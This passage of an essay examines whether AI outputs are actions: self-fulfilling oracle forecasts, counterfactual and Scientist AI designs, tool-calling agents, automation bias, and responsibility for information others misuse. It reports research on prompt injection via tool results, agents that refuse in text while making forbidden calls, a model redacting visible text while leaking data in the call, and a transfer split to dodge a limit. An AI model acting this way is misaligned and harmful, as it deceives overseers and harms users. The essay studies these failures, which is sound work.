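The accurate forecast gets the worst score, and the best scores go to two false forecasts, that a run is impossible and that it is certain. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* shows more generally that, when predictions affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes, because events that are nearly certain to happen or not to happen are easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that scoring an oracle on its accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. In this example, it could do that equally well by calming the depositors or by frightening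 nearly all of them.

### When several forecasts are accurate

Now suppose that depositors respond to a threshold. Any forecast below 50% reassures them, and the chance of a run is 5%. Any forecast of 50% or more causes panic, and the chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% are then both accurate and have the same expected penalty (0.0475), so neither accuracy nor the scoring rule favours one over the other. But the oracle's choice between them largely determines whether the bank survives. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that in cases like this, the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

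Whether selecting the forecast is an action seems to depend on how the oracle selects it. Suppose a program tries forecasts in order and stops at the first consistent one. It publishes "5%" if it starts from 0% and "95%" if it starts from 100%, so a programmer who had never thought about banks could cause a run by having it start from 100%. The program would have no reason for preferring a run, so by Anscombe's test it would not have caused one intentionally. But suppose the developers had trained the oracle using the profits of an investor who bets against banks as the reward. It would then publish "95%" because doing so leads to a profit, and would have published "5%" if that had been more profitable. Such an oracle comes close to meeting Kenton and colleagues' functional definition of an agent, even though its output is the same text.

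A defender of the oracle cannot say in either case that the oracle merely reported the facts, because before publication no fact about the bank made 95% the right answer rather than 5%.

In other cases, no published forecast is accurate. Suppose a bank run has a 90% chance of happening unless the government guarantees the deposits, which it will do if the published forecast is at least 50%. The guarantee would cut the chance to 5%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. The most accurate forecast is just under 50%, which is off by a little over 40 percentage points and leaves a run 90% likely. A forecast of exactly 50% is off by 45 points but probably prevents the run. Insisting that a warning stay accurate after publication is therefore a mistake. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future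 risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a way to remove the incentive to manipulate. Their counterfactual oracle produces an answer, and a random process occasionally hides it from everyone. They call this an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits to see what happens, compares the outcome with the hidden answer and gives the oracle a score. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer afterwards. The reward is

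*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity that people asked about, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule.

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by tricking readers. It also doesn't know in advance whether its answer will be erased, so its best strategy is always to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. People then read most of these predictions.

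For the first bank, the counterfactual oracle answers 10%. Publishing that answer raises the chance of a run to 18%, so the forecast is too low, but publishing it does much less damage than publishing the accurate forecast of 50%. For the bank with two accurate forecasts, the oracle answers 5% if depositors stay calm without a forecast, and the answer remains accurate when they read it. For the bank that the government might rescue, the oracle answers 90%, which prompts the rescue and makes the forecast wrong in the way its users would want.

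Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network predicted 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for the ones people read. This is how the design should work, since a prediction for that company would have had to be 10.5 to be accurate once people read it. The experiment illustrates the difference between the two kinds of accuracy, but it did not test whether the design would contain a system capable of manipulation, because the network could only output a number.

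The oracle can learn to answer a question only if something can check its answer without anyone having read it. To train it on the forager's question, a laboratory would have to identify the mushroom after each erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If nobody tests the treatment after an erasure, the score doesn't measure whether the answer was right, and training on it would not make the answers people do read any more useful. The oracle must also be unable to tamper with the scoring system.

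Another difficulty arises if people react to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle's best answer may then depend on what people will do after reading the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to go without an answer.

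Even if all of this works, answers can still cause harm, because the design only removes a reason for producing harmful ones. The chance of a run still rose from 10% to 18% because people read an honest forecast. A cook who wants to know how much death cap would kill his guest could also get an accurate answer, because the oracle's reward does not depend on what he does with it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. A system that can only say "yes" or "no" could hardly persuade anyone to release it. But a single "yes" could still start a bank run, so they advise asking such an oracle only questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it. They also warn against combining oracles. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 answers, and two oracles limited to five bits each could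 each supply half of a dangerous message.

Commercial chatbots resemble neither design, because people read their answers before rating them. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio helps to lead, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training models to please people amounts to training them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

### Scientist AI

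The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues is the most developed current form of the proposal. They concede that even a question-answering oracle "may be viewed as an agent", since its answers inform people who act, so they don't rely on premise 3. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world and the pursuit of goals. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the system's effects to giving probabilities and eliminate the goals.

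The system would have one component that proposes explanations of the data and another that uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. It would also treat what people write differently than a language model does. If a post on a foraging forum says that white mushrooms under oaks are edible, the system records only that somebody wrote this. Whether the mushrooms are edible is a separate, unobserved fact, and the system estimates its probability based on what would best explain the post and the rest of the data. The aim is to learn from people's statements without learning to imitate them. The system averages over all plausible explanations, so if one of them implies that the mushroom is deadly, the answer should reflect that possibility.

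Their safeguards against hidden goals include keeping no memory between questions and having only one correct probability for each question. The second safeguard fails if a question assumes something with zero probability, because the correct answer is then undefined and the system could say anything without penalty. They also argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer, and the system's starting assumptions halve a theory's probability for every additional bit. An agenda that took only ten bits to describe would make the theory 1,024 times less likely initially. That seems to make elaborate schemes unlikely, but the size of the penalty depends on how compactly the system's language can express a goal.

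*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a formal argument. Its central requirement is that training must never reward, rank or select versions of the predictor based on the consequences of publishing its predictions. The predictor learns only to explain a fixed set of data. It can still forecast the effects of its answers, as a meteorologist can predict that a storm warning will empty the beaches without wanting them empty.

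The 2025 proposal favoured asking the system to imagine that its output had no influence. The 2026 version also has the system predict the effect of each answer it might give, and separate code that people can inspect chooses what to release. If several forecasts are consistent, that code picks one by a written rule, such as choosing the safest. Whoever wrote the rule has then made the choice between "5%" and "95%", which is clearly an action.

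A guardrail also compares the odds of harm with and without an answer, and withholds the answer if it would raise the odds too much. For the first bank, the accurate forecast raises the odds of a run ninefold, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, so a guardrail that allowed at most a threefold increase would withhold it. If depositors knew this rule, they might treat silence about a bank as bad news, so the predictor would have to estimate the effects of silence too. The paper lists releasing an answer among the "candidate actions" that the guardrail must assess, which contradicts premise 3.

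### How far the safety argument reaches

The main theorem concerns dangerous predictors, meaning those that would cause a specified harm with more than a chosen probability even behind the guardrail. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is defined by sorting all possible predictors into groups that do about equally well on the training objective. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. In a made-up example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

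The argument depends on the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues consider only harms that require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. If a harm required 20 independent errors, each with a one-in-ten chance, the probability of making all of them would be 1 in 10²⁰. They argue that *C* is small because training provides no information about which predictors would be harmful, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident.

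But errors are often not independent. A predictor that wrongly took one toxin to be harmless would underestimate the danger of every plan that used it, so a single mistake would produce many mutually consistent errors. The paper answers that any such pattern is still rare among predictors that do equally well, and that any tendency of training to favour it counts towards *C*. This answer is coherent, but it depends heavily on *C* being small, which the paper supports with arguments rather than measurements.

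Developers also might not keep to the central requirement, which forbids them to choose between versions of a system by how well their predictions turn out after release. It would also rule out keeping the version that customers liked best, as most software companies routinely do, so it constrains business decisions as well as the algorithm.

Another objection is that a model's answers might not reflect what it has worked out internally. AI researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The paper argues that the predictor can support its answers with explanations in ordinary language, that training penalises incoherent explanations, and that a hidden plan would tend to appear in them. The paper acknowledges that this solves only part of the problem, because the network might contain information that it cannot put into words.

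The theorem also has a limited scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that it covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that people build on top of the predictor. The forager's case is an honest mistake, and the murderous cook's is misuse. A Scientist AI could satisfy the theorem and still give the forager a high probability that his death cap was edible, if its data weren't enough to tell the two species apart. He would at least get a probability instead of a flat assurance, and might decide that a 10% chance of liver failure was too great a risk.

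The evidence so far is theoretical. The paper specifies what the process for sorting claims from facts must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's July 2026 statement proposes experiments to test the assumptions but reports no results. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which it said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

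Critics also doubt that the system would arrive in time, since frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. In an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero describes such extensions as the direction of its current research. This is roughly what Gwern predicted, though in LawZero's design the tools would be in separate code that people could audit. The theorem about the predictor does not establish that the resulting agent would be safe.

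## Text that a machine carries out

LawZero's design puts separate code between the predictor's answer and its effects. Most tool-using agents have fewer steps between text and effect, and a program often carries out the text without anyone reading it first.

### From a string to an operation

The simplest agents consist of an ordinary chat model, a list of tools and a small program that connects them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents, without memory or a separate part for planning. Suppose a shop connects such an agent to its customer database, and an employee asks it to remove customer 7731, who wants to close his account.

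1. The program puts the employee's request into a prompt, along with a description of each tool. One tool might have the name `delete_user` and require an account number.
2. The model produces tokens one at a time, as it does for any reply. This time they spell out a request in the format that the prompt specified: `{"tool": "delete_user", "user_id": 7731}`.
3. The program looks for text in this format. If it finds none, it displays the output as an ordinary reply. If it finds a request, it parses it, which means separating the name of the tool from the details. It also checks that the tool exists and that the account number is a number.
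4. The program runs the tool, which logs in to the database and tells it to delete the record.
5. The program adds the result, perhaps "1 record deleted", to the prompt and runs the model again. The model then requests another operation or writes a message to the employee.

Ordinary software performs the deletion at step 4, but the string has already determined which tool will run and on which account.

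If a chat window displays the same string to a programmer who asked how to delete an account, customer 7731's account stays in place, and the programmer can study the command, correct it or close the window. Li and Zhao use nearly the same command as an example of text with no content harm. When the database receives the command, it deletes the record after checking only that the shop's program has permission to do so. It cannot check whether the customer wanted to leave. If the shop has no backup, it may never recover the record.

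The check at step 3 catches a misspelled tool name, but it would pass a request to delete customer 7713, even if the model had confused that customer with one who has a similar number. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between tool calls that meet the required format and tool calls that are safe. A stricter system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) did not close the gap.

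The loop also brings outside text into the prompt. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) notes that agents treat a tool's result as fact when they choose the next step, and that result can be a document that a stranger wrote. Li and Zhao describe a test in which such a document contained a request to delete account 7731. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist planted instructions obeyed in 78% of attacks of this type, because the request contained none of the wording it had learned to associate with danger.

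### Whose deletion it is

An employee who types the command himself has deleted the record. When an AI agent deletes it, the deletion could be attributed to the model that wrote the command, the program that ran it, or the two together.

The deletion depends on both the model's output and the software that carries it out. If the model had written 7713 instead of 7731, the same program would have deleted a different customer's account. The same output would have deleted nothing if somebody had disconnected the database. The agent can delete accounts because the program carries out any valid request, and this customer lost his account because the model wrote his number.

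A thermostat and a boiler divide the work similarly. The thermostat only closes a circuit, and the boiler would burn gas whichever thermostat closed it. People say that the heating warmed the house, and they name a part only when something needs repair. "The agent deleted the account" seems also to describe the whole loop. It can be true even if the model fails every test of action that Anscombe and Davidson proposed.

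When a program acts on a model's text, the right repair depends on which of the two failed. An importer might ask a model about each crate of mushrooms and use a program that sends the crate to the shops if the reply contains the letters "edible". If the model replies that a crate is inedible, the program still sends it to the shops, because "inedible" contains "edible". The model's answer was right, so training it further wouldn't help.

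Failures are usually harder to trace than this. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, points out that in many systems a single run of the model both assesses the situation and decides whether to answer, ask a question or call a tool, so nobody can inspect the decision separately. Sun proposes separating the assessment from the rule for acting on it. The shop's model might estimate the probability that the customer wants to leave, and a written rule might allow deletion only above 99%. After a wrongful deletion, the shop could find out whether the estimate was bad or the rule was too lax.

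Dividing the work can also leave a step unchecked. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model that recognised a request as an attempt to manipulate it. The model requested four sets of credentials anyway, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The controls blocked the requests in that run, but the requests would have succeeded in the runs without controls. A developer who omits access controls because the model has learned to refuse could therefore leave such requests unchecked, since the model may make them on the assumption that the controls exist.

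### When a human reader stops being a check

The forager could have doubted the chatbot's answer. A text-only system seems safer than an agent in large part because a person can do this. In some arrangements, a person is still involved but provides little of that protection.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a command to free up disk space and pastes it into his computer without reading it, and the command deletes his photographs. The chatbot only produces text, and by Davidson's definition deleting the photographs was the user's own action, because he ran the command intentionally. Yet he did by hand what the shop's program does at steps 3 and 4, and he would have pasted a different command just as readily. Overconfidence adds to the problem. In "Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?" (2023), Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure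 code than those without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

Another user has to approve each of an agent's steps by clicking "allow". After a few hundred harmless steps, he clicks without reading. In the importer's case, no person is involved. The model replies with a plain English sentence, and the program always follows its advice. The crate therefore moves just as it would if the model had made a tool call, even though the developer could truthfully say that the model only gives advice.

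How much protection remains depends on whether the decision to go ahead varies with what the step is. That means comparing two probabilities:

P(go ahead | the step is harmful) and P(go ahead | the step is harmless).

A reader is a check only to the extent that the first is lower than the second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent proposes 1,000 steps, of which 10 are harmful.

| Who decides | Harmless steps that go ahead | Harmful steps that go ahead |
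|---|---|---|
| A reader who examines each step | 970 of 990 | 1 of 10 |
| A reader who approves by habit | 980 of 990 | 10 of 10 |
| A program that always follows the model | 990 of 990 | 10 of 10 |

The second reader rejects ten steps, perhaps because of an interruption, but none of them is harmful, so he prevents about as much harm as the program does.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), had volunteers monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its recommendations when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them. They did worse on the monitoring task than people who had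 no aid.

Expertise helps people catch a machine's mistakes, but not reliably. In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

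Repeated prompts also seem to make people less careful. In a 2006 review, Van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in prescribing software. Many of the overrides were probably justified, because the software also warned about trivial problems, but frequent trivial warnings can teach people to dismiss prompts.

The participants in these studies weren't approving an agent's tool calls, so the results don't show how often users click "allow" without reading. They suggest that approval is most likely to become a formality when the agent is nearly always right and asks often. People may therefore supervise a more reliable agent less carefully, much as foragers may stop checking a chatbot that rarely errs.

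An attentive supervisor also needs the approval window to show the operation itself, not only the model's description of it. Cartagena and Teixeira found cases in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its visible text in place of personal data, while the tool call contained the actual data, such as social security numbers. A supervisor who read only the text would have had good reason to think the model had prevented a leak, and would have approved one.

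### What models write and what they do

A model's text can also be inconsistent with its tool calls on whether to take a step at all. Tang and colleagues tested nine models on 328 situations in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered. Another language model simulated the tools. In one test, the model read a short description of the situation and the action and said whether the action was risky. In a second, it answered the same question after reading the full record of the agent's steps. In a third, it took the agent's place just before the risky step, and a language model graded what it did.

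| Model | Recognised the risk in a description | Recognised it in the full record | Acted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |

The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in the more capable models, though all nine are now old. The table probably makes the gap look wider than it is. Every situation in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In the last test, only the top grade on a four-point scale counted as safe. The last column also does not estimate how often agents take risks in ordinary work, because the researchers had selected situations in which agents went wrong.

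Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of the tools more cleanly by giving two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the same 250 requests to transfer money, with and without a transfer tool. The rules prohibited any transfer above $1,000 and any attempt to split a larger one. Without the tool, Llama never recommended breaking the rules, but with it, Llama broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment.

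Mistral's results were less consistent. With the tool, it broke the rules or tried to in 76% of the "internal adjustment" cases but in none of the plain ones. When a request claimed an emergency, it broke the rules in 18% of cases, in its text when it had no tool and in its tool calls when it had one. The tool therefore made no measurable difference in the emergency cases, and the claim in the paper's abstract that both models complied perfectly in text is wrong.

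Gupta and colleagues took the harmful requests that each model refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but the matching requests with tools led to unsafe calls for about 150 of those 289, or 52%. The lowest figure among the five models was 10%, for Command R 7B, but it rarely used tools, and every call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests were worded differently and named specific tools, which may explain part of the difference from chat.

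In these comparisons the refusal and the unsafe call come from separate runs, but other researchers have found both in the same run. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), a study from Clark University and other institutions, reports that several models wrote refusals that followed the rules while still proposing unsafe tool calls.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. It gave 30 models 108 clearly unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, in five languages and with varying kinds of social pressure. In 8.57% of the 16,822 cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it made a harmful call while also refusing or raising an ethical objection. A language model labelled the cases. One of the researchers checked a sample of 83 by hand and found that only about two thirds of those labelled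 as doing both were labelled correctly, so the true figure may be lower.

In the same study, the results depended heavily on the prompt and the language. Removing the instruction to evaluate requests ethically raised the share of harmful actions from 2.76% to 13.64%. With the instruction in place, Llama 3.1 8B still acted harmfully in 1.23% of cases in English and 40.22% in Hindi. More expensive models generally did better.

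Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models that were recent in February 2026, mostly with requests designed to trick them. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times, and in 211 of those cases (79%) it also attempted a forbidden tool call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its text refusals. When the system prompt stressed safety, the six models together still refused in text while attempting a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs.

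"Refused while acting" may not accurately describe all of these cases. The researchers scored the last message, which the model wrote after its tool calls. A model could have opened a patient's record, noticed that it was confidential and then declined to pass it on. That refusal would be sincere, as far as the word applies, but the model would already have read the record. Someone reviewing only the conversation would think the model had behaved well.

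All of these experiments used simulated tools, so no real customer lost an account. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had accessed other organisations' real systems without authorisation.

### Why a correct judgement may not stop the step

One explanation for the gap is that the model loses track of the danger by the time it chooses an action. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against this. The study used three open-weight models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect, in a simulated workplace. Each model saw a situation in two forms. In one it labelled a proposed action ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it chose among several tool calls. In 60 test situations, the action was possible but against the rules. Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked and still preferred it in 16 of them, Mistral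 Small 3.2 in 35 and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

A simple statistical classifier that had learned to detect danger from the models' activity while they were judging could still detect it, less accurately, while they were choosing, so the information was still there. The researchers then pushed the activity that controlled the judgement towards BLOCK. This reliably changed the judgement, but it affected the choice only 1% to 4% as much as directly altering the activity that controlled the choice.

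The study measured which tool call each model gave the highest probability, without running any tools. It covers only three medium-sized models in artificial situations. But Gupta and colleagues found a related result in their five models, where an unsafe call became more likely as a pattern of activity associated with refusing grew weaker. Restoring the pattern's strength prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

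Adding the written verdict BLOCK to the prompt did change the models' choices in Chen and colleagues' study. A written judgement seems to influence the next step more than the internal state that would have produced it. This may help explain why a separate reviewer works fairly well. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model examine each proposed step and return written criticism if it detected a risk. Together with a summary of the situation in general terms, this review raised the average share of safe behaviour from about 14% to 69% without making the agents less helpful.

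Agents may also need permission to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that most agents have a "compulsion to act", and that explicitly allowing them to quit made them considerably safer and only slightly less helpful.

None of this makes the model's judgement reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Li and Zhao argue that the program should enforce the limits just before it runs the tool. Enforcement does prevent harm, but it doesn't seem to change what models attempt. Cartagena and Teixeira detected no difference in how often models attempted forbidden calls with and without blocking, although they could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. An operator who counts only completed violations may therefore overestimate how well the model behaves, and discover the mistake after removing the block.

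A block also stops only what its author thought to forbid. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, because of a $1,000 limit. With the transfer tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. A program that checked each request against the limit would have approved both.

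## Moral responsibility when someone else acts on the information

Suppose a cook asks a mycologist which mushroom in his basket is deadly. She answers correctly, and he serves it to a guest he hates. Most people would say that the cook killed the guest and the mycologist did not. This judgement is the best defence of the original argument, and it doesn't depend on the first three premises. Someone could accept that answering is an action and that a text-only product can be dangerous, but still hold that whoever supplied the information bears no responsibility because the user chose freely.

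Even if the defence succeeded, it would establish only who was to blame, not how likely anyone was to die. The guest is in the same danger whether the cook alone is to blame or the mycologist shares the blame. She could also poison a friend through an honest mistake for which she deserves no blame.

### When a free choice counts as the cause

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). A house fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped cigarette, but people call only the cigarette the cause. *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018) draws two principles from their account. People pick out whatever was abnormal in the circumstances as the cause, so oxygen could be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that normally excludes it. They also single out deliberate human acts, even predictable ones.

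The defence relies on the second principle. According to Hart and Honoré, a "free deliberate and informed act" intended to exploit a situation breaks the causal connection between whatever created the situation and the harm. The cook exploits what the mycologist told him, so on this account he caused the death and she did not.

A later choice has this effect only under certain conditions. *Causation in the Law*, in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the conditions that courts in Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States apply. Among other things, the later actor must have a motive that the first person did not supply, and must usually have intended the harm or at least been reckless about it. He must not be acting under threat, or be very young, insane or very drunk.

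Honoré also gave a reason for limiting responsibility in this way in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law* (2005). A student who passes an exam might have failed without her parents, her teacher, her doctor or her boyfriend. If they had all achieved the result as much as she had, the success would not be especially hers, and people would lose some of their sense of who they are. The same goes for failures and crimes. If everyone who ever taught the cook about mushrooms were as responsible for the poisoning as he is, it would hardly be his crime.

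Critics complained that Hart and Honoré's only evidence of how people assign causes was their own sense of English usage. Summers argues that psychological experiments have since supported both principles, but also show that the principles need refining. He adds that a correct description of how people assign causes would not show that judges should assign them the same way. Hart and Honoré acknowledged that people who understood these habits of thought might no longer want them to dominate judgements of responsibility.

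Causing a death is also different from being responsible for it. A detective who learns that the cook poisoned the guest knows why he died, but she may still want to question the mycologist. Honoré noted that law and morality often hold people responsible for advising, encouraging, helping or misinforming somebody who then does harm, even when nobody would say that they caused that person to do it.

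### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

A second way to defend the informant is to say that she did not do harm but merely allowed it. Philosophers usually think that people need a stronger justification for doing harm than for allowing it. Philippa Foot drew the line between starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events and letting one run its course. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland add a third category, enabling, which Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains with three versions of an accident:

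- Sue pushes a cart, which rolls down a hill and injures Bill. She does harm.
- The cart is already rolling, and Sue does not put a rock in its path. She allows harm.
- A rock would have stopped the cart, but Sue takes it away. She enables harm.

In the third version, Sue's action matters to what happens, but no complete causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill. Under Foot's account, she would merely be allowing the harm. Barry and Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it.

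The mycologist's answer looks like enabling, because it removes an obstacle, the cook's ignorance. If she had watched him slice the mushroom and said nothing, she would have allowed the harm. But roles can blur this difference. The forum essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* uses Foot's example of an actor who stays home on the night she is due to star in a play, and asks whether she ruined the performance or only allowed it to be ruined. A company that sells a foraging assistant also has a role, so if its product fails to mention a deadly species, the company may be doing more than allowing harm.

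In simple cases, Barry and Øverland understand a complete causal process as a transfer or release of energy. If this were the only kind of complete causal process, nobody could do harm by talking, and a liar who persuaded a forager to eat a deadly mushroom would only have enabled his death. Woollard objects that an unbroken sequence can include a registrar pronouncing a couple married or a payment by internet banking. She also describes a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Victor's car would stop the boulder, but Bob drives the car away. Woollard thinks Bob does harm because he removes something of Victor's that was protecting him. One could extend this to a forager who rightly suspects that his mushroom is poisonous. His suspicion protects him, so a liar who talks him out of it has arguably done harm too.

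An informant who only enabled a harm may still deserve serious blame. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland ran an experiment on who should compensate the victim. Participants treated enabling more like doing harm when the enabler was culpable, and more like allowing it when she was innocent. The philosopher Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, made a similar point about rights. The right to keep the police out of one's home is easier to override than the right to keep other citizens out, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by another citizen. Quinn thought blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden.

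### Helping someone else do wrong

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue more directly against the defence. They use "complicity" to mean a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The lookout in a bank robbery is more than complicit, because he is one of the robbers. Somebody who pardons a wrong that is entirely past may be less than complicit, because the pardon contributes nothing to it.

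The helper's part is secondary because the wrongdoer chose freely, so that free choice can hardly clear the helper of responsibility. If the cook had been sleepwalking, there would have been no murder, and the mycologist could not have been complicit in one.

Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold. The helper need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or act jointly with him, and knowingly contributing is enough. Above that threshold, complicity comes in degrees, and they express the blame for it as

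blame = *f*(badness of the wrong, responsibility for the contribution, extent of the contribution, shared purpose).

The formula lists the factors that matter but not how to weigh them. In the mycologist's case, the wrong is worse if the cook murders the guest than if the guest only gets an upset stomach. She is less responsible for her contribution if the cook threatened her. She shares the cook's purpose if she also wants the guest dead, but not if she answers to get rid of a tiresome questioner. The extent of her contribution depends partly on how proximate, reversible and frequent it was. If she has second thoughts, she can warn the guest, which makes her contribution easier to reverse than a chatbot's, because a chatbot usually doesn't know who the intended victim is.

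The formula measures blame, all else being equal. Lepora and Goodin accept that a complicit act can still be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

### Four tests of the defence

The table applies the main conditions for an intervening choice to different users. "Motive of his own" means a motive the informant did not supply.

| User | Acts freely | Knows what the mushroom can do | Motive of his own | Responsible agent |
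|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forager who gets a false answer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cook who wants to poison a guest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young child | Yes | Not fully | Usually | No |
| Adult in a suicidal crisis | Doubtful | Yes | Not if the informant encouraged him | Doubtful |

**The user was deceived.** The forager freely chose to eat the mushroom, but without knowing it was deadly, so his choice doesn't reduce the informant's responsibility. How much blame she deserves depends on why she was wrong. A liar deserves a great deal, someone who barely glanced at the basket deserves some, and an expert who was misled by a very unusual specimen may deserve none. If she said she was unsure and told him to check the base of the stem, and he didn't bother, his choice does reduce her responsibility, because he knew enough to decide whether to take the risk. A general notice under every chatbot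 reply that answers may contain errors reduces responsibility less than a specific warning like hers.

**The cook asked in order to poison someone.** He meets every condition, so this is the defence's best case. If the mycologist had no reason to suspect him, his choice removes her responsibility. If she knew his plan, his choice only reduces her responsibility, because she knowingly helped him commit murder. In cases between these two, her responsibility depends on what she should have noticed. Asking which mushrooms are deadly isn't suspicious by itself, since worried parents often ask that, but asking for help hiding one from a dinner guest is.

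**The user is a child or in crisis.** A six-year-old who learns which mushroom is deadly and slips it into his brother's soup may know the word "deadly" without grasping what it means. His choice does not reduce the responsibility of an adult who told him, knowing he was a child. An adult in crisis is a harder case because he may understand the facts, and treating every unhappy adult as a child would be insulting and might discourage him from talking to anyone. But a suicidal wish is often temporary, and acting on it isn't a clear case of free choice. His choice therefore seems to reduce the informant's responsibility only slightly if she could see the state he was in, and not at all if she had encouraged the wish. If she had no way of knowing, she may deserve no blame, but because of her ignorance rather than his choice. Unlike a printed mushroom guide, a chatbot may have access to hours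 of earlier messages that show the user's age or state of mind.

**The same answer was one search away.** This has no row in the table because it concerns what would have happened without the informant, not the user's choice. It doesn't reduce the responsibility of an informant who misled the forager, because a false answer is no better for also appearing on a website. It does reduce the responsibility of someone who knowingly answered the cook. According to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they judge how essential a contribution was by considering other ways things might have gone. In most of these, the cook would have found the answer himself.

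But it doesn't remove her responsibility. If it did, and ten people each told the cook what he wanted to know, each could point to the other nine, and nobody would be complicit. Honoré gives the example of a victim who has swallowed a lethal poison but is fatally wounded before it takes effect. The wound counts as the cause of death, even though the victim would have died anyway. The law seems mixed on this point. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records that courts hold people liable when their act pre-empted another sufficient cause, but not when it failed to make the harm more likely.

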